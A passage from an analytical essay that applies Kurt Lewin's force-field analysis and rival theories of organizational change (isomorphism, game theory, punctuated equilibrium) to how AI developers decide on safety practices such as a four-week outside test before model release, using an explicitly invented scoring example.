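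AI developers are much less likely than surgeons to learn from outcomes. Surgeons repeat similar operations thousands of times and know within weeks which patients died, yet data from 200,000 operations in Ontario were not enough to show whether the checklist cut deaths by a tenth. A company that releases a few models a year, each different from the last, is closer to NASA's position. It has only a short run of successes, which would look much the same whether the risk were 1% or close to zero.

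Surgery also changes slowly enough for a fixed list to stay useful. Surgeons will still need to confirm the patient's name and the side of the operation in 20 years, but a list of tests written for last year's AI models may miss what this year's models can do. It makes more sense for a developer to set lasting rules for who must test a model and who may stop its release, and to leave the tests open to revision.

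In 2003, NASA's schedule pressure came from a promised date and the fear of losing political support if it missed that date, not from a rival about to launch a competing shuttle. An agreement among AI developers to slow down would remove the pressure from rivals, but each company would still face pressure from product launches, budgets and investors' expectations. AI developers compare less well with NASA on outside investigation. After each shuttle accident, outside investigators obtained NASA's records, questioned its managers and published what they found, whereas most of what outsiders know about the Hugging Face intrusion comes from OpenAI.

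## Limits of the force-field model

Anyone can list the forces for and against a safety practice at a hospital, NASA or an AI developer. In many guides to force-field analysis, managers also score the forces. The simplest rule, from a teaching page titled *force field analysis*, is to score each force from 1 (weak) to 5 (strong), add up each side, and go ahead if the forces in favor have the higher total.

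Lewin's own work contains no such rule. Interest in his field theory fell after his death. *Kurt Lewin's field theory* (Burnes and Cooke, 2013) describes force-field analysis as a variant of the theory that became widely used only in the 1990s. Some objections to the model apply only to the later worksheet, while others also apply to the theory.

### A chart for a four-week test

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to give outside testers four weeks with every new model before release. Its managers score the forces for and against from 1 to 10. All the numbers in this example are invented.

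| Force | First chart | Rival's launch gets closer | Rival adopts the same rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reputation | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Staff who want the test | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| A recent incident | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total for the test** | **11** | **11** | **13** |
| Rival's launch | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Cost | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Unclear results | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Total against the test** | **10** | **12** | **6** |

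In the first chart, the forces for the test outscore those against it by 11 to 10. Then the managers hear that a rival will launch within weeks and raise their score for competitive pressure from 5 to 7. The forces against the test now lead by 12 to 11, although neither the AI model's dangers nor the quality of the test has changed.

In the last column, the rival announces that it will also give testers four weeks. The managers no longer fear losing customers while they wait, so that score falls, but four others change too. Skipping the test now looks careless. Staff who want the test can point to the rival's example or leave to work for the rival. The test gets more expensive because both companies need the same few testers, and its results become a little clearer because testers can compare two models. Someone who treated the rival's decision as a single change would have lowered only the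 first score.

### Scores without a unit

The scores at most rank the forces, so a score of 4 for the incident and 2 for cost doesn't mean that the incident matters twice as much. Even the ranking isn't enough to decide what to do, because the first two charts have the same ranking, with the rival's launch at the top, but lead to opposite recommendations.

Small errors are enough to change the result. If each of the seven scores in the first chart were equally likely to be right, one point too high or one point too low, the drivers would fail to outscore the restraints 41% of the time. Some errors will also lean in one direction. *Focusing leadership through force field analysis* (2003) criticizes the usual ways of applying the tool for leaving it open to mental shortcuts that distort judgment. For example, a recent incident may get too high a score because it is easy to remember.

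Lewin knew he couldn't measure the forces. In *Field Theory in Social Science*, he writes that psychologists had measured them only in a limited area of individual psychology, and he leaves the rest to future work. He also thought the combined effect of the forces was easier to observe than the strength of each one.

Lewin's theory also gives a level of practice, whereas the worksheet gives only a yes or a no to a proposal. In the theory, the forces balance at the present level, so an accurate chart of present practice should always come out even. If it comes out at 11 to 10, either the practice is already changing or somebody has scored a force wrongly. The worksheet avoids this problem by scoring a proposal instead of present practice.

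The same invented scores show the difference. Let the test last $w$ weeks. Suppose the drivers stay at 11 and unclear results stay at 3, while the other two restraints grow with the length of the test and reach their charted values at four weeks. The forces balance when

$$11 = 3 + 0.5w + 1.25w,$$

which gives about 4.6 weeks. If the rival's launch gets closer, 1.25 becomes 1.75 and the balance falls to about 3.6 weeks. The worksheet changed its answer from yes to no, but on this reading the developer would only shorten the test by a week. The scores still have no unit, but the length of the test does, and people can check it. Managers might learn more by asking each other how many weeks they would accept if the rival weren't about to launch.

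*Force field analysis*, an NHS Education for Scotland guide for health workers, says the discussion is often more valuable than the final scores. That seems right. If one manager gives cost a 2 and another gives it a 6, they should find out what each is counting before they average the scores.

### Forces that change each other

Swanson and Creed (2014), in *Sharpening the focus of force field analysis*, applied the method to organizational cases, interviews and their own experience. They found, from evidence that depends on interpretation, that charting internal and external forces did not fully explain what happened. The invented chart has the same weakness, since one decision by a rival changed five of its seven scores.

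Lewin would probably have agreed that the force-field model has limits. He held that social events depend on the whole situation, not on a few selected items. In his studies of boys' clubs, one boy's attack made another readier to attack, which provoked the first boy further. A list of forces at one moment misses this kind of loop. AI testing could also create a loop, in which a serious fault found by outside testers becomes a new incident and strengthens the case for the next test. Lewin thought a simplified diagram could show what effect a manager needed to achieve, but that the manager would have to return to the full situation to work out how.

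The same force can also push in opposite directions at different times. In Lewin's example, the high price of a piece of meat discourages a housewife from buying it, but once she has bought it, the price makes her determined that nobody will waste it. Similarly, the cost of training a model is a reason for caution before training starts, but once the developer has spent the money, it becomes a reason to release the model quickly and start earning it back.

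A single law can push developers toward safety practices and away from them at the same time. California's SB 53 punishes large developers for breaking their published frameworks, which gives them a reason both to keep their promises and to promise less. Anthropic's strict thresholds likewise encouraged staff to build safeguards but also tempted them to conclude that a model hadn't reached the thresholds. Managers could list such a force in both columns, which would leave the balance unchanged but show the opposing effects that a net score hides. A law that pushes 7 toward safety and 5 against it has the same net score as one that only pushes 2 toward it, but its effect is much less predictable because a new legal opinion could remove the 5.

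### Whose forces, and whose resistance?

A worksheet in a University of Birmingham guide to managing change defines the forces as staff perceptions of a factor and its influence, so the result depends on which staff fill it in. Suppose a developer's safety team scores the four-week test 15 to 6 in favor, and its sales team scores it 14 to 7 against. The average is 11 to 10 in favor, which matches neither team's view. It also doesn't predict the decision if the head of sales can veto the test.

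The force-field worksheet omits Lewin's method for handling people who see the same situation differently. To predict the course of a marriage, he drew the situation as the husband saw it and as the wife saw it, then worked out what each would do next. Each would be surprised by the other's move, so he then drew both pictures again. Lewin thought predicting a war between two nations required the same procedure. He accepted that analyzing every member of a large group would be impractical, but an AI developer could feasibly draw separate charts for its safety staff, its sales staff and the executive who approves launches.

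Critics have accused Lewin of ignoring power and politics and of favoring change from the top down. In the 2004 article, Burnes disputes both criticisms. The first describes Lewin's theory poorly, since his main example is racial discrimination. But the theory doesn't explain much about what happens when a chief executive overrules everyone else. Management also set limits on participation at Harwood, so the second criticism partly applies to the practice, even if Lewin himself wanted something more democratic.

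According to Dent and Goldberg's *Challenging Resistance to Change* (1999), Lewin used "resistance to change" to mean a force in the whole system that affects managers and employees equally. Later writers increasingly used the phrase for a psychological problem that employees have and managers must overcome. Dent and Goldberg want to drop the term because they think the later meaning makes change harder to understand and carry out.

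The picture of staff resisting change fits AI developers especially badly. In July 2026, employees asked for help slowing research that their own companies were speeding up. When safety staff want a longer test and executives want an earlier launch, it would be odd to look for the resistance among the staff. Writers may not need to drop the term "resistance", but they should say who objects, to what change, and why.

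### Explaining whatever happened

An analyst can say that the drivers were stronger if the developer adopts the four-week test, and that the restraints were stronger if it doesn't. We learn nothing from an explanation that fits both outcomes unless we have evidence about the forces that doesn't come from the outcome.

The force-field model allows two explanations of Anthropic's pause on general releases in November 2026. Concern about misuse may have grown, or the pressure against pausing may have weakened because Anthropic had just launched a very strong model and had less to lose by waiting.

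Lewin's study of war bonds suggests a way to tell which forces have changed. During the Second World War, American government researchers interviewed people about why they kept their bonds or cashed them in. The most common reason for cashing them in was a financial emergency, such as an illness. Reasons for keeping them included patriotism, the security of having savings, and higher interest. Fewer people cashed in bonds after Pearl Harbor, and the interviews pointed to stronger patriotism rather than fewer emergencies. Lewin reasoned that redemptions should rise when the war ended, and they did.

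The interviews supplied evidence about the forces that was separate from the redemption figures. But Lewin published this reasoning after the war, when he could already see the result. The end of the war also changed more than patriotism, since many people lost well-paid war work and may have needed the cash.

A developer could use the model better by recording its scores and predictions before it decides. Suppose its managers write that a rival's launch is the only thing preventing a four-week test, and the rival then postpones the launch by three months. If the developer still doesn't run the test, the managers were either wrong about what was preventing it or using the rival as an excuse.

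### When practice never settles

It is strange to describe a company that releases a new model every few weeks as a balance of forces. Long before the AI boom, critics similarly objected that Lewin assumed organizations operate in a stable state. Burnes rejects this criticism too, because Lewin recognized that the forces can shift quickly and radically in a crisis, after which new routines emerge.

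Lewin's equilibrium exists only if practices return to their previous state after a small disturbance, and his theory predicts very little without an equilibrium. It would be hard to show that an AI developer's practices return in this way, because each release involves a different model, different rivals and often different rules.

A steadily moving balance is easier for the model to handle. Lewin wrote that practice should be judged against a group's capacity whenever that capacity is changing, and he therefore measured bond redemptions as a share of all the bonds people held. In one of Bavelas's factory experiments, beginners learned faster when their instructor had received special training. When the old instructor returned, their speed went back to the learning curve they would have followed without the special instructor, rather than to its starting level, so the balance was stable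 even though it was rising.

For AI, this suggests measuring a test against what the model can do. Four weeks of testing, like a fixed level of security, becomes less adequate as models improve. A developer that keeps lengthening its tests can still lag behind. Suppose the balance of forces calls for one more week of testing each quarter, and the developer closes a third of the gap each quarter. It will end up permanently two weeks behind, since

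$$(2 + 1) \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 2.$$

The company would be responding to the drivers at a constant rate, but somebody might conclude that it is ignoring them, because a chart at every meeting would show the drivers exceeding the restraining forces.

### How much of the three-step model is Lewin's?

The three steps attributed to Lewin, unfreezing, moving and refreezing, are now at least as famous as the balance of forces. Cummings, Bridgman and Brown compared what Lewin wrote about the steps with later accounts in *Unfreezing change as three steps* (2015) and concluded that he "never developed such a model". In a Social Science Space interview, *Bringing Foundational Research in from the Cold* (2015), they explain that later writers took a short summary from one of Lewin's last articles and turned it into a sequence for managers to follow in any organization. Textbooks of the 1970s and 1980s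 added a diagram and called it Lewin's classical model.

In the 2019 article, Burnes replies that the steps were new names for ideas that Lewin had been working on since the 1920s. "Moving", for instance, replaced "locomotion", Lewin's earlier term for a change of position within a field. Burnes also cites a comparison of 15 models of change from different disciplines, most of which follow a similar sequence. This similarity is weak support if some of the models' designers had learned the sequence from the textbooks.

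Burnes and Cummings and colleagues disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The three-step wording is certainly Lewin's and comes from a section headed "Changing as Three Steps". Burnes accepts that Lewin never drew the textbook diagram and that the usual presentation is too simple. Lewin expected people to repeat the process, checking the facts after each action. Cummings and colleagues are therefore right that the textbook recipe isn't Lewin's, though the ideas behind it were more than a passing remark, as Burnes argues.

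This matters because people trust the recipe more when it carries a great psychologist's name. *Force field Analysis*, a guide from the University of Cambridge's Institute for Manufacturing, merges the steps with the chart, telling organizations to unfreeze the forces and then create an imbalance between them. A developer that follows such a guide may assume that Lewin tested the whole procedure, but his experiments mostly concerned group discussion and decisions. Cummings and colleagues think the recipe has distracted people from what they see as the main lesson of Harwood, that the people affected should be involved from the start.

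### Why organizations grow alike

Other theories can predict things that a force-field chart can't. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave three reasons why organizations in the same field become so similar. Governments and powerful partners impose the same requirements on all of them. Organizations that are unsure what works copy others that seem successful or respectable. And professionals who trained together and move between employers bring the same ideas about good practice to each one.

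This theory predicts what a practice will look like as well as whether developers will adopt it. If one respected developer gives testers four weeks, others will probably choose four weeks too, even if nobody knows whether two would be enough or eight too few. A late adopter may run the test even if its own managers would have scored it 12 to 11 against. One could check this by comparing how long developers test models that differ in danger. Testing times should be about the same if developers copy each other, but longest for the most dangerous model if they respond mainly to danger.

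The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 looks much like copying, encouraged by governments and by competition for staff. The theory has more trouble explaining differences between companies, such as why Anthropic did not follow OpenAI into a training pause in August 2026. It also doesn't explain why one company acts before the others.

### What each company expects of its rival

The scores in a force-field chart depend on what each company expects the other to do, which is where game theory starts. For the developer whose rival is about to launch, the forces against testing outweigh those for it by 12 to 11 if the rival doesn't test. If the rival does test, the forces for testing outweigh those against it by 13 to 6. If the rival's managers have the same charts, the industry can settle with both companies testing or with neither, and a chart isn't enough to predict which.

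Game theory therefore predicts that practice can change suddenly when one company learns something credible about the other, even if its law, staff and budget stay the same. It also has less trouble with units. In the first of the two-company games described earlier, where proceeding always pays, a ranking of the four possible outcomes is enough to predict that both companies will proceed. (Calculating how confident a company must be in its rival before it waits does require real numbers.)

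These games usually treat a company as one player with settled preferences, so they can't explain why a warning that OpenAI's staff saw in May 2026 never reached the people who could act on it. Lewin described each party's situation separately, which is better suited to explaining that. He himself hoped to borrow the mathematics that economists were developing for competing groups.

### Long quiet periods and sudden change

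Punctuated equilibrium, a theory social scientists borrowed from evolutionary biology, describes the pace of change. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that public policy changes very little for long periods because of institutional habits, vested interests and people's limited attention. Then a shift in government or public opinion brings a large change quickly.

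The theory predicts that AI developers will make many tiny adjustments and a few big reforms, with little in between. Warnings may pile up without visible effect until one event gets everyone's attention. OpenAI's reforms after the Hugging Face intrusion fit this pattern reasonably well. On a scored chart, by contrast, a slightly stronger driver should produce a slightly longer test or tip a decision that was already close. Lewin's own theory can explain sudden change better than the chart can, because it allows the forces to reverse direction once practice has moved far enough.

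Punctuated equilibrium can also be made to fit almost any history after the fact, since almost any history contains quiet periods and busy ones. Strong pressure doesn't guarantee sudden change. Michael Givel (2006) found that American states' tobacco policy did not change suddenly between 1990 and 2003, despite a large campaign to change it.

A 1988 study by the psychologist Connie Gersick allows a more precise prediction. She observed project groups with deadlines and found that each group kept to its first approach until about halfway through its allotted time, then changed it sharply, whether it had days or months. If AI teams behave the same way, they are most likely to accept a proposal for a four-week test about halfway between the start of a project and its launch date. By the last few weeks, the team will have chosen its plan and will mostly be trying to finish it.
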